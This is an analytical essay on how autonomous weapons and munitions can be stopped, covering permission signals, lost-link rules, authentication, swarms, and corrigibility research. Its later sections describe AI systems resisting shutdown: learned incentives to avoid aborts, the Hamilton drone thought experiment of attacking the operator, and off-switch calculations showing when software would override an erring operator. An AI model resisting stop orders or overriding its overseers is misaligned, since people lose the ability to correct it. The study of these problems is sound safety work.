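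Cold War bombers followed a version of the second design. When the US Strategic Air Command (SAC) launched its nuclear bombers on a warning, they flew to a set point outside Soviet territory and turned back unless they received a coded order to go on. SAC first called this rule "fail-safe" and later "positive control". A radio failure would waste a flight rather than cause an accidental nuclear attack. The rule depended on the bombers having a crew, enough fuel and an airfield to return to. A ballistic missile has none of these, so it cannot turn back if an order fails to arrive.

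American nuclear engineers still apply the principle before launch. According to the Arms Control Association, the Air Force requires software safeguards that make it much easier to inhibit a launch than to enable one. These safeguards make launch difficult for everyone except the president. As Blair (2020) points out in *Loose Cannons*, the command system as a whole is meant to carry out a president's order quickly.

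The argument against permission signals in conventional war is that they give the enemy an easy defence. A jammer that blocks all signals within two kilometres of a command post would stop every attack on it that needs permission. Suppose that one attack in a hundred is aimed at the wrong target and the operator always notices. Under complete jamming, munitions that continue by default carry out all hundred attacks, while those that need permission carry out none. Requiring permission is then better only if preventing the one mistaken attack matters more than carrying out the 99 correct ones. That could easily be true near a hospital, but it probably isn't for munitions hunting radars at sea.

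### How many missions a permission signal would halt

Radio links drop messages even without enemy interference, so a designer has to decide how long the weapon should keep operating without receiving one. Suppose the console sends a permission message every second during a ten-minute mission, 600 in all, and 10 percent go missing independently. The munition stops only after three misses in a row.

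Any particular group of three messages has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of going missing, but the mission offers almost 600 places for such a run to begin. A new run has to follow a message that arrived, so the expected number of runs is about

0.1³ + 597 × 0.9 × 0.1³ = 0.54

and the chance of at least one is about 1 − e^(−0.54), or 42 percent. More than four missions in ten would halt with no enemy action and no decision by the operator.

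Requiring six missed messages before a halt reduces false halts to about one mission in 1,900. It also doubles the longest delay between the last permission and the stop, from three seconds to six. In six seconds, a munition flying at 600 kilometres per hour covers a kilometre. If jamming destroys half the messages, about 99 percent of missions still halt, on average after about two minutes.

A better remedy is to send messages more often while tolerating the same length of silence. At ten messages a second, the designer can require 30 missed messages in a row and still have the weapon stop within three seconds.

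| Messages per second | Misses that trigger a stop | Longest delay | Missions halted if 10% are lost | Missions halted if 50% are lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 s | 42% | almost all |
| 1 | 6 | 6 s | 0.05% | 99% |
| 10 | 30 | 3 s | almost none | about 1 in 360,000 |

The promising result in the last row depends heavily on the assumption that losses are independent. A ridge that hides the munition for four seconds blocks all 40 messages sent in that time and halts the mission under the three-second rule. A jammer that blocks everything has the same effect. Sending more messages helps when the link is noisy, but not when there is no link. If the transmitter has no spare power, sending more messages also leaves less energy for each one, and frequent transmissions make it easier for the enemy to locate the operator.

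False halts matter less if the munition can recover from them. A gap in permissions could disable its ability to attack until the next valid permission arrives, without ending the mission. With a six-miss rule and half the messages lost, almost every mission would include such a hold, but the holds would total only about nine seconds in ten minutes. This works while the munition is circling in search of a target. During the final dive there is no time for a hold, so the munition has to break off or hit.

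### What the weapon does after losing contact

Every weapon with a link needs a lost-link rule, a pre-programmed instruction for what to do when it stops receiving messages from its operator. A weapon without an explicit rule still does something, such as flying on until its battery runs out.

| Lost-link rule | Where it works best | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Return | The weapon can navigate home and land | The attack fails, and an enemy who follows the weapon may find its crew |
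| Loiter | The interruption is short | The weapon uses up fuel and gives defenders time to shoot it down |
| Land | There is open ground below | An armed weapon and its secret codes may fall into other hands |
| Self-destruct | Nobody is underneath | The owner loses the weapon, and the charge may fail or hurt people below |
| Continue | The operator has already chosen the target and little can change | Nobody can correct a mistake |

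A munition can apply several of these rules in sequence. It could switch off its ability to attack after three seconds without a signal, climb to get a clear line to its operator, circle for two minutes and then fly to an empty field chosen before launch. Climbing helps if a hill blocked the signal, but it may expose the munition to more jammers and guns. Circling only delays the choice of what to do next, because the fuel eventually runs out.

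Returning home also requires the weapon to know where it is, and jammers often block satellite navigation along with the control link. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a drone from the company KrattWorks that compares its camera view with stored satellite images. If it gets lost, it can return home or fly on through the jamming until it picks up the navigation signal again. Either choice is harmless for an unarmed scout, but an armed drone would abandon its mission by returning and continue it by flying on.

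Some drones continue very crudely after the link breaks. Drawing on early videos, The War Zone's *Automated Terminal Attack Capability Appears To Be Making Its Way Into Ukraine's* suggests that some claims of automation were overblown, because an autopilot may simply have held the drone's course. A drone that only holds its course cannot pick a new target, but it also cannot respond when the original target drives away and something else takes its place.

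Human crews have followed a "continue" rule too. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, Leys recalls the Soviet submarine B-59 during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The crew had been out of contact with their command for two days, carried nuclear torpedoes and had permission to use them without asking Moscow. American ships were dropping practice depth charges, which the crew took for an attack. The second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, refused his consent, which under Soviet procedure prevented the launch. An autonomous weapon that has lost its link has no one on board to refuse as Arkhipov did and can only follow the rule its designers gave it.

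### What the US directives require after lost contact

Continuing towards a target that the operator chose is much less risky than choosing a new one, and American policy has distinguished between the two. The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's directive included a rule for semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. On unmanned platforms, these weapons had to be designed not to select and attack new targets if communications were degraded or lost, but they were still allowed to attack a target the operator had already selected. Early versions of the American Switchblade 600 loitering munition could do this, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

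The 2012 rule did not cover autonomous weapons, and three senior officials could approve a semi-autonomous weapon that did not comply with it.

The Department of Defense left the lost-communications clause out of the 2023 version. Designers therefore no longer have a plain instruction about lost links, but the practical change is smaller than the deletion suggests. A weapon that switches to choosing its own targets when the link fails would have an autonomous mode, so it would generally still need senior approval. The 2023 text instead requires a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the intended time and area to end the engagement or get more input from an operator. If the link is down, it can only end the engagement. A weapon that loses its link but remains within the intended time and area can continue.

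The directive's wording may change again. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that.

### Forged and replayed orders

A message that arrives intact may come from the enemy. If a weapon obeyed any signal in the right format, the enemy could stop a whole attack with a cheap transmitter. The weapon therefore has to authenticate the order, or check that it came from someone entitled to send it.

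In the usual method, the console and the weapon share a secret number called a key. The console runs the message and the key through a function that produces a short authentication code, and sends the code with the message. The weapon repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and accepts the message only if the two codes match. An enemy who changes "continue" to "stop" cannot work out the new code without the key, and guessing is very unlikely to work if the weapon limits the number of attempts. A 32-bit code has about 4.3 billion possible values, so 100 guesses have about a 1 in 43 million chance of success.

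The code alone does not stop an enemy from recording a genuine stop order on Monday and replaying it on Tuesday. The code will still match because the operator's console produced it. Designers therefore include a sequence number in the message and in the calculation of the code. The weapon stores the highest number it has accepted and rejects any message whose number isn't higher. If it has accepted message 40 and then misses three, it can still accept message 44, but it will reject a recording of message 12. Enemies do intercept drone signals. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a Russian intercept of a Ukrainian drone's video feed, although receiving video falls far short of forging a command.

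Each permission message also needs an expiry time, and the weapon needs its own reliable clock to check it. Otherwise, an enemy could record and block some of the messages, then release them later, in the right order and with valid codes, to keep the weapon attacking after its operator has stopped sending them.

An enemy can also obtain keys by capturing a weapon that lands or fails to explode. If every munition has its own key, the enemy gains control over only the one it already has, but the operator must send a separate message to each munition. A shared key lets the operator stop them all with one message, but one captured munition may compromise the rest.

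### When an order might be genuine

Strict authentication can make a weapon reject a genuine stop order, because jamming can damage the order so badly that its code no longer matches. A message that fails the check could therefore be either a damaged order or a forgery. Whether the weapon should obey it depends on how likely each is, and on how much harm would come from obeying a forgery or ignoring a genuine order.

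Let g be the probability that the order is genuine, H the harm that a true stop prevents, and C the cost of a false stop. Obeying prevents an expected harm of g × H and incurs an expected cost of (1 − g) × C. The weapon should therefore obey when

g / (1 − g) > C / H

The weapon should obey when the odds that the order is genuine exceed the harm from a false stop divided by the harm that a true stop prevents. Suppose a false stop wastes a munition and lets a truck escape, while a true stop saves a bus full of civilians, and planners judge saving the bus 20 times as important. The munition should then obey at any odds better than 1 to 20, which is a probability of about 5 percent. For an interceptor that protects a crowded ship, a false stop could be ten times worse than the mistake that a true stop prevents, and the probability that the order is genuine would have to be at least 91 percent.

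The odds that an order which fails authentication is genuine depend on how the enemy behaves. Suppose that in 1,000 missions operators send ten stop orders, three of which arrive damaged, and the enemy sends 50 forgeries, almost all of which fail authentication. The odds are then 3 to 50, slightly better than 1 to 20, so the munition with the bus in its path should obey even an order that fails. But an enemy who discovers this policy will send a forgery on every mission. The odds then fall to 3 to 1,000, and obeying orders that fail no longer makes sense.

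A lenient check is therefore hard to sustain against an opponent who learns. Designers do better to keep the check strict and help genuine orders pass it, by repeating them and adding bits that let the receiver correct transmission errors. They can also reduce C. A munition could respond to a doubtful order by holding its attack for ten seconds and asking for confirmation, which does much less harm to the mission than abandoning it. The munition would have to limit the number of holds, or the enemy could keep it waiting until its fuel ran out.

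### The debate over destroying nuclear missiles after launch

Frankel's 1990 proposal raised the same questions about nuclear missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1971 that after an accidental or unauthorised launch, the country responsible would make every effort to render the weapon harmless or destroy it. Frankel pointed out that the United States had no means of doing so, because its nuclear missiles in service could not be destroyed by remote control. Safety officers could destroy missiles this way on test flights, and one had destroyed the space shuttle Challenger's boosters after the accident.

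He proposed a "destructive action link", a receiver on each warhead or missile that would trigger its destruction when it received a coded signal. The code would be a random number stored in the missile in advance. An enemy who intercepted one number would learn nothing about the others. A missile can be destroyed only once, so its code would never need to be reused, whereas a loitering munition may be ordered to stop and resume several times.

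Air force commanders had opposed the idea long before Frankel wrote. According to Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, General Thomas Power, who led SAC, argued that a recall or self-destruct mechanism would let knowledgeable agents "dud" the weapon. Amida also cites the author Eric Schlosser, who wrote that SAC kept the mechanism used in test flights off operational missiles because it feared the Soviets might detonate them all in flight. If deterrence depends on missiles arriving, a stolen stop code could be as damaging as a successful attack on the silos.

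Frankel responded by proposing ways to make stolen codes less useful. Command centres could store the codes for different missiles in separate places, or split each code so that no single centre held all of it. As a last resort, leaders who had irrevocably decided on war could send a "disable code" that permanently switched off the destruction mechanism, so that even an enemy with every destruction code could not use them.

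The disable code addresses Power's objection reasonably well, because leaders could send it before the missiles left the ground, while the links were still intact. It also creates a new way for the safeguard to fail, because someone who launched without authority and had the code could remove the only means of stopping the missile. Frankel suggested keeping disable codes high in the chain of command even when authority to launch had passed to lower levels.

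Retired submarine commanders objected that the extra equipment would make missiles more complicated and less reliable. They were even more hostile to locks that would prevent them from firing without a code. Of the two, they somewhat preferred destruction after launch, which would still let them fire without a code.

Another worry was that a president who believed missiles could be stopped might launch them as a bluff, or "play chicken" in Frankel's phrase. Frankel thought forty years of nuclear history made this unlikely. But he also argued that about 20 extra minutes to check a warning would make it more credible that a country would launch before enemy missiles landed, and that this credibility would be valuable as a deterrent. These two positions are in tension, because the second assumes that leaders are more willing to launch when they can change their minds.

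The same temptation exists with conventional weapons. If a stop order prevents 80 percent of mistaken attacks, it cuts the harm per launch to a fifth. A commander who then launches five times as often, with the same share of mistakes, causes as much total harm as before.

### Stopping a swarm when only part of it receives the order

A swarm is a group of weapons that coordinate with one another. *Autonomous Systems Wage War* reports that Ukraine regularly uses small swarms under a single pilot, with people deciding on the use of force in advance. A Ukrainian officer said of this arrangement, "You set the target and they do the rest."

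A stop order is less likely to reach every weapon in a group than to reach any one of them. Suppose an operator broadcasts the order to 20 munitions and each has a 90 percent chance of receiving it. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 20 receive it is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. On average, two munitions miss the order and keep attacking.

If each munition repeats the order to three neighbours over links that are also 90 percent reliable, a munition misses it only if the operator's broadcast and all three neighbours' relays fail to reach it. The probability of this is 0.1 × 0.19³, or about 0.07 percent, and the chance that all 20 receive the order rises to about 99 percent. Relaying does not overcome a jammer that covers half the swarm, because the munitions inside its range receive nothing from their neighbours either. It also spreads a forged order quickly unless each munition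 checks the operator's original code before obeying the order and passing it on.

A partial stop can cause the remaining munitions to attack additional targets. Swarm software often reassigns the targets of missing members to the survivors. If ten munitions stop and go silent, the other ten may treat them as shot down and take over their targets. An order that cancels a target is safer here than one that stops a particular munition, because the munitions that receive it can relay the cancellation to the others.

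Permission signals suit swarms better than stop orders do, because the operator can stop the whole group by ceasing to transmit, without any munition having to receive a message. However, the false halts in the earlier example add up across a swarm. With one message a second and a three-miss rule, about eight of the 20 munitions would halt falsely during a ten-minute mission even without jamming. Letting the munitions share permissions would reduce these false halts, since one that missed a message could get it from a neighbour. But if the shared messages had no expiry time, the munitions could keep one another attacking long after the operator had stopped sending.

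## Whether the weapon's software carries out the order

After an order reaches the munition and passes the authentication check, the weapon's software still has to read it, put it ahead of the attack and switch off whatever would otherwise lead to an explosion. The software may fail to do this because it has a fault, because its designers ranked the mission above the order, or because it was trained by trial and error and learned to avoid being stopped. Real weapons have had software faults and designs that put the mission first, but learned resistance to a stop order is still theoretical in weapons.

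### Faults and mission-first designs

A munition's computer processes camera images, navigation updates and radio messages. Suppose it handles them in order of arrival, spends 50 milliseconds on each, and has 40 waiting when the stop order arrives. The order then waits two seconds, ten times as long as the earlier example allowed for processing. In that time, a munition flying at 600 kilometres per hour covers about 330 metres. If every object in view adds to the queue, the delay is longest over a crowded target.

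Engineers can let a stop order interrupt whatever the computer is doing. This helps, but the stop routine may still have to wait for memory that the image software has locked. If the program crashes, nothing carries out the order. Many computers have a watchdog timer, which restarts the program when it stops responding. But if the stop order was stored only in working memory, the restart erases it and the munition resumes its attack.

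Software faults can stay hidden for a long time. In 1991 a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an Iraqi missile because a small timing error in its software had built up over days of continuous running. *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (Hall 2017), by an analyst then on the US Joint Staff, lists program malfunction and jamming among the reasons autonomous systems might not follow orders. There is little public evidence on how often a fault has caused a weapon to fail to carry out a valid stop order, because the weapon usually destroys itself in the attack and its owner has little reason to publish the details.

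With a mission-first design, an attack can continue after a freeze order even though the software works as designed. The US Strategic Air Command chose to put the mission first when it left destruct mechanisms off its operational missiles, as did the makers of drones that carry on after losing their communications link. Sometimes a design puts the mission first by accident, as in 2003, when readying a Patriot launcher also allowed it to fire. A designer might also make a munition ignore course changes in the last two seconds of its dive to keep it accurate, without considering that an abort is a course change. Engineers can correct an accidental priority once they notice it, but operators need to know about it until it is fixed.

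### When being stopped counts as a loss

In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward for the results. Over many attempts it develops a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. If a destroyed target earns 10 points and an aborted attack earns none, any behaviour that makes aborts rarer raises the score. This doesn't require the software to fear death or feel anything else.

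How the weapon's software could interfere with an abort depends on its abilities. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues write in *Corrigibility* (2015) that it is straightforward to program a simple agent to shut down when somebody presses a button, and that the problem arises only when the agent is intelligent enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button, manipulating its programmers or building other agents that have no button. An image recogniser connected to an autopilot considers none of these, but it could still learn something cruder, such as diving more steeply because steep dives in the simulator left the operator less time to abort.

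The general argument for expecting an agent to resist a freeze order is that almost any goal is easier to achieve if the agent keeps running. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that an agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something it has found on a walk but drops it when told to, because being told changes what the dog prefers. This is a good reply for an agent that has learned to care about instructions, but it is weaker for a munition trained only to hit targets, because nothing in its reward represents the operator's wishes.

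Some language models have kept working on a task after being told they were about to be shut down, although clearer instructions greatly reduced this behaviour. These results do not show how a weapon's guidance software would respond to a stop order, because that software is trained differently and usually receives a coded command rather than a sentence it has to interpret.

### Colonel Hamilton's drone

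The best-known story about a weapon resisting its operator describes an event that never happened. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to PolitiFact, he described a simulated test in which a drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human giving the final instruction. Training had taught the drone that destroying the sites was preferable, so when the human said no, it attacked the human. After it was trained not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communication tower the operator was using.

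The story spread widely, and on 2 June the society added a correction. Hamilton said he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* also quotes him as saying "We've never run that experiment".

The thought experiment illustrates a point that Soares and colleagues had made eight years earlier. They argued that penalizing particular kinds of resistance leaves the reason for resisting in place, so a capable agent will look for a kind that the penalties do not cover. In the thought experiment, the agent does this by attacking the tower.

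The story also depends on the drone being allowed to attack when it receives no signal, because otherwise destroying the tower would not help it. If its designers had required a permission signal, the drone could not have scored after losing the tower. Protecting the tower would then have helped it score, but so would deceiving the operator into giving permission or forging the signal, if it were capable of either.

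### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a machine that calculates the value of its actions would leave its off switch working. In their game, a robot can act immediately without consulting anyone, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while a human decides whether to switch it off. The result rests on five premises:

- The robot's goal is to produce value for the human.
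- The robot is uncertain how much value its planned action has.
- The human knows the value, although she cannot write it down as a formula, and tends to choose accordingly.
- Waiting costs nothing, and being switched off has a value of zero.
- The human's decision is the robot's only source of further information.

Under these premises, a stop order from someone who knows the action's value is evidence that the action would be harmful, so a robot that aims to help does better by staying off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human never errs, waiting for the human's decision is at least as good as the alternatives, and strictly better if the robot thinks the action might turn out either good or bad.

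The result fails if the human's choice is unrelated to the value of the action. A random switch-off would give the robot no information about that value, so the robot would do better to follow its own estimate. The result also weakens if the robot is certain of the value, because it then has a reason to wait for the human only if the human never makes a mistake.

Suppose a weapon's software scores a correct attack at +10 and a mistaken one at −50, and estimates a 90 percent chance that a particular attack is correct. Attacking without asking is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. A faultless human would permit every correct attack and stop every mistaken one, so deferring to that human would be worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average.

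Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the game to people who err with any given probability. If the operator makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the attack is correct or mistaken, deferring is worth

0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 50 × e = 9 − 14e

This equals 4 when e is 5/14, or about 36 percent. Above that error rate, the software gets a better average result by attacking without asking.

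| Operator's error rate | Value of deferring | Value of attacking alone | Chance the attack is a mistake, given a stop order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.0 | 4.0 | 100% |
| 10% | 7.6 | 4.0 | 50% |
| 20% | 6.2 | 4.0 | 31% |
| 36% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 17% |
| 40% | 3.4 | 4.0 | 14% |

The last column shows why. A stop order from an operator who errs 10 percent of the time raises the chance that the attack is a mistake from 10 to 50 percent. At a 40 percent error rate, the order raises that chance only to 14 percent, so continuing is still worth slightly more than stopping.

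### What the game implies for stressed operators

Operators make more errors under stress. Software that followed this calculation would defer to an operator who errs 10 percent of the time when calm, but might override the same person if the error rate rose to 40 percent under fire. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defend such an override in a civilian case, arguing that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

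Stress also affects the software's judgement. Suppose decoys raise the share of mistaken attacks from 10 to 15 percent. Attacking alone is then worth only 1.0, while deferring to an operator with a 40 percent error rate is worth 2.1. The software should defer, but it will attack alone if it still uses the 10 percent figure. Overconfidence has an even larger effect. If the software's estimate of its mistaken attacks is only 1 percent, it will stop deferring once the operator's error rate exceeds about 5 percent.

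It also matters whether the operator errs toward approving attacks or stopping them. An operator who always approves stops no attacks, correct or mistaken, so deferring is worth 4, the same as attacking alone. With the operator from the earlier example, who stops 80 percent of mistaken attacks and 10 percent of correct ones, deferring is worth 7.1, much more than attacking alone.

A weapon's designers should not let the software decide in this way whether to obey. The calculation requires an accurate estimate of the software's error rate in battle, which is hardest to obtain when enemies are trying to deceive it. It also requires somebody to decide that a mistaken attack is five times as bad as a correct one is good. The software can reasonably use an estimate of the operator's workload to ask for confirmation earlier or to wait longer before attacking, but it should ignore that estimate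 once the operator has given a valid stop order.

Researchers have also found problems with the premises. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that when the machine has information the human lacks, the best joint strategy sometimes has the machine avoid shutdown, even if the human is perfectly rational. A munition would be in that position if its heat sensor showed something that the operator's video did not. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises another objection, found in Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), that an agent that starts with wrong beliefs about people's values or rationality can still resist correction.

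Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that making a machine less certain generally strengthens its incentive to defer, but too much uncertainty makes it ineffective.

### Utility indifference

Another approach is to make the software score the same whether or not anyone stops it. Soares and colleagues start with a normal score for doing the task and a separate score for shutting down. If the shutdown score is too low, the software has a reason to prevent shutdown. If it is too high, the software has a reason to cause shutdown, possibly by behaving badly enough that somebody presses the shutdown button.

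Utility indifference, a technique developed by Stuart Armstrong, adds a correction that makes the two outcomes equal in expectation:

correction = expected normal score if nobody presses the button − expected shutdown score if somebody does

Suppose a munition's expected score is 4 for attacking and 0 for stopping. The correction is then 4. If a clearer view of the target raises the expected score for attacking to 9, the correction rises to 9. The munition never gains by avoiding the order, and once the order arrives, it gets the best score by shutting down properly.

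But an agent that is indifferent to being stopped is also indifferent to whether the stop command works. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. The agent would not give up anything, however small, to make the machines obey a shutdown command. Likewise, a munition that could delegate its attack to a second munition would have no reason to check that the second one could be stopped.

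The technique also creates an incentive that Soares and colleagues call managing the news. Suppose an agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it expects 5. It could build an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The expected score if the button isn't pressed is then 10, because that happens only after heads. The correction gives the agent the same 10 when the button is pressed, so building the arm appears to double its expected score. A munition with this incentive might behave alarmingly after spotting a decoy to get itself stopped.

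How designers calculate the correction also matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* considers a simple version that compensates the agent only once it has reached the point where somebody can press the button. An agent will bypass that point if it gains even slightly by doing so. *Human Control* (2023) sets out conditions under which indifference works, including that the operator stays vigilant and that the agent can still obey no matter what it has done earlier. A munition in the last second of its dive doesn't meet the obedience condition because it can no longer stop.

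### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, considers what an agent learns from repeated stops during training, whereas indifference concerns what it calculates about a possible stop. In their example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and whenever it does, a human shuts the robot down and brings it inside. These shutdowns lower the average reward for going outside to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, which nobody intended.

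A learning agent is safely interruptible if repeated interruptions do not stop it from eventually learning the behaviour that would be best without them. One proposed way to achieve this is to keep the interruptions out of what the robot learns about the task. The operator's command temporarily replaces the robot's actions, and the learning method estimates each action's value as if no further interruptions would occur.

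Some common methods already have this property. Q-learning values an action by its immediate reward plus the value of the best action available next. Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent takes next, even if an operator forced that action. Suppose a munition in a simulator can approach through a supervised sector, where a completed attack earns a reward of 10 but operators abort half of the attacks, or through an unsupervised sector, where nobody can intervene and an attack earns 7. Q-learning values the supervised route at 10 and chooses it. Sarsa values that route at 5 and learns to choose the unsupervised one. Orseau and Armstrong show that a small change removes this bias by making Sarsa learn from the action its own policy would have chosen.

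The proofs of this guarantee for Q-learning and Sarsa require an agent that can return to every situation and try every action repeatedly. This is possible in a simulator, but not for a munition that explodes. The agent must also sometimes ignore an interruption during training so that it can keep exploring, which is acceptable in simulation but not with a live warhead. The chance that it obeys rises towards 100 percent over time.

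Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether safe interruptibility extends easily to policy-search methods, such as policy gradient, which adjust the policy directly. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, classifies standard policy gradient as not safely interruptible, though a simple modification sometimes helps.

A safely interruptible agent also behaves as though nobody will stop it again. It therefore has no reason to resist a stop order, but also no reason to prepare for one, for instance by choosing a route over open ground. If the program crashes, what it learned about interruptions makes no difference.

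### An independent cutoff

Engineers can avoid many of these problems with an independent cutoff, a stop mechanism that does not depend on the targeting software. On a munition, it could be a switch in the electrical circuit that fires the warhead, with its own receiver, small processor and battery. A valid stop order opens the switch. The main computer may still guide the munition to the target and send the firing signal, but no current reaches the detonator.

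The cutoff can also use a simple timer that keeps the switch closed only while valid permission signals keep arriving, so a crashed, overloaded or hacked main computer cannot extend its own permission. Hall warns that a cyber attack might let an enemy take control of an autonomous weapon. A cutoff protects against this if the main computer cannot change the cutoff's program or keys.

A cutoff adds less protection if it shares a weakness with the main system. If both ran on the same power supply and the cutoff needed power to open the switch, one power failure could disable both. A switch that opens when it loses power removes that shared weakness but wastes some munitions. The switch must also be able to interrupt every route to detonation, because a separate mechanical fuze could otherwise set off the warhead on impact.

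A cutoff cannot detect that a target is wrong, such as a hospital mistaken for a headquarters, so it helps only if someone notices the error. It also cannot withdraw a target that the munition has already sent to the rest of its swarm, or keep the munition itself from falling on someone.

Soares and colleagues object to restraining an agent that already has a reason to resist, because a smarter agent might find a way around restraints its makers thought were secure. A physical switch is still a strong safeguard for a munition that cannot rewire its own circuits. The objection is more serious if the software can plan broadly, communicate with other machines or influence the people who maintain the cutoff.

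### Runtime assurance

After a cutoff disarms a munition, a person or software still has to fly it. Runtime assurance pairs a complex controller, such as a neural network, with a simple monitor and a simple backup controller. The complex controller normally flies the munition, while the monitor repeatedly checks that controller's commands against a few rules and hands control to the backup if a command is about to break one. Engineers can verify the monitor and backup much more thoroughly than the neural network because the monitor and backup are small.

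For a stop order, the rule might be that once a valid order arrives, the warhead stays disarmed and the munition turns away from its target. If the main software has not complied within a tenth of a second, the backup autopilot takes over and flies a preset path. The monitor responds the same way whether the cause was a crash, a queued order, a mission-first design or a learned policy.

The monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed. Suppose a munition must not cross a boundary. It banks at 45 degrees to turn, and needs one second to detect the problem and begin the turn. At 50 metres per second, the turn has a radius of about 255 metres, so the backup must take over while a boundary straight ahead is still at least 305 metres away. At 100 metres per second, that distance is about 1,120 metres. In a small area of operations, a monitor set cautiously would keep turning a fast munition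 back much of the time.

The monitor can only enforce rules about things it can measure. It can measure position, speed, elapsed time and the state of the firing circuit fairly easily. To determine whether a vehicle is carrying soldiers or civilians, it would need image-recognition software nearly as complex as the software it supervises. False satellite-navigation signals can also make the monitor miscalculate where the weapon is relative to the boundary, unless it has an independent way to check its position. Even a reliable monitor will produce the wrong result if the rule it enforces is badly chosen.

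### Machines that refuse to attack

Some roboticists have proposed designing weapons to reject orders for unlawful attacks. For example, a munition ordered to strike a building might detect a hospital marking and abort the strike. This has a very different effect from rejecting a freeze order, which could allow an attack to continue. Still, one might worry that software able to reject one order could reject any of them.

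Suppose the operator and the software each recognise 80 percent of mistaken attacks, independently of one another. If the software always obeys the operator, 20 percent of mistaken attacks go ahead. Allowing the software to refuse to attack adds a second safeguard and reduces the figure to 4 percent. If the software can refuse to stop, however, the operator's stop order works only when the software agrees, which weakens the existing safeguard and raises the figure to 36 percent.

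The veto on attacking also blocks some correct attacks. If the operator and the software each independently reject 10 percent of them, 19 percent never happen. This matters much more in air defence than for a munition that searches for trucks. An enemy who learned what makes the software refuse could also protect ammunition trucks by painting hospital markings on them.

Carrying out a stop order literally can cause harm, for example by sending a munition down into a crowd. In such cases, the software should choose a safer way to stop while keeping the warhead disarmed. It has some discretion over where the munition goes, but none over whether to continue the attack.

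### How soldiers compare

People do not always obey cease-fire orders either. Gunfire can drown out a shout, a radio can fail, and a frightened or angry soldier may keep shooting after hearing the order. Aboard USS Gettysburg in 2024, calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored. Soldiers may also doubt that an order is genuine. The Japanese lieutenant Hiroo Onoda kept fighting in the Philippines until 1974 because he thought leaflets announcing the end of the Second World War were enemy tricks. He surrendered only after his former commander relieved him of duty in person.

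A soldier who misses the order can recover in ways that a munition usually cannot. He may notice that everyone else has stopped firing, or a comrade may grab his arm. He can also stop without any order when he sees a white flag or a child. But well-designed software does not panic or seek revenge, and it can respond in a fraction of a second.

Munitions that run the same software are also more likely than soldiers to all fail to stop at once. If each of 100 soldiers independently has a 5 percent chance of missing or disobeying a cease-fire, an average of five will continue, and there is practically no chance that all 100 will. If 100 munitions run the same program, and there is a 5 percent chance that it has a fault that blocks the stop order in that situation, the average is also five, but all 100 will stop in 19 cases out of 20 and all 100 will continue in the other.

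## What stopping does to a weapon physically

A weapon that has carried out a stop order still has speed, fuel and explosives. Whether it is safe depends on the type of machine and its surroundings. If the power is cut, a ground robot on a level road stays where it is, but a quadcopter falls and can hit anyone below.

### Three ways to stop a machine

Designers of factory machinery use an international standard, IEC 60204-1, that defines three stop categories. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarises them:

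- Category 0 immediately cuts power to the actuators, the motors and other parts that move the machine.
- Category 1 uses power to bring the machine to a controlled stop, and then cuts it.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

Even a category 0 stop takes time. According to the robot manual *Glossaries*, a robot arm may leave its programmed path during such a stop, because each joint brakes as fast as it can. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* tells people to stay out of a machine's working area while the machine coasts. In a category 2 stop, the arm keeps to its path and its motors still have power afterwards, according to Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*. A machine that still has power can start moving again by mistake. wenglor's *Stop Category* allows only categories 0 and 1 in an emergency.

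These rules suit a machine that is bolted to the floor. They carry over to some weapons much better than to others.

| Weapon | Category 0: cut power at once | Category 1: stop, then cut power | Category 2: stop and keep power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun turret | The barrel coasts and may sweep across friendly troops | The barrel stops in a safe direction | The gun stays aimed and can fire again |
| Ground robot | It halts on level ground but may roll down a slope | It halts and locks its brakes | It holds its position until the battery runs out |
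| Multirotor drone | It falls | It lands, then stops its rotors | It hovers until the battery runs low |
| Fixed-wing munition | It glides or dives without control | It has to come down first | It can only circle |
| Boat | It coasts, then drifts | It slows under control, then drifts | It holds its position against wind and current |
| Missile in flight | It continues on roughly the same path | It cannot stop before impact | It cannot stop before impact |

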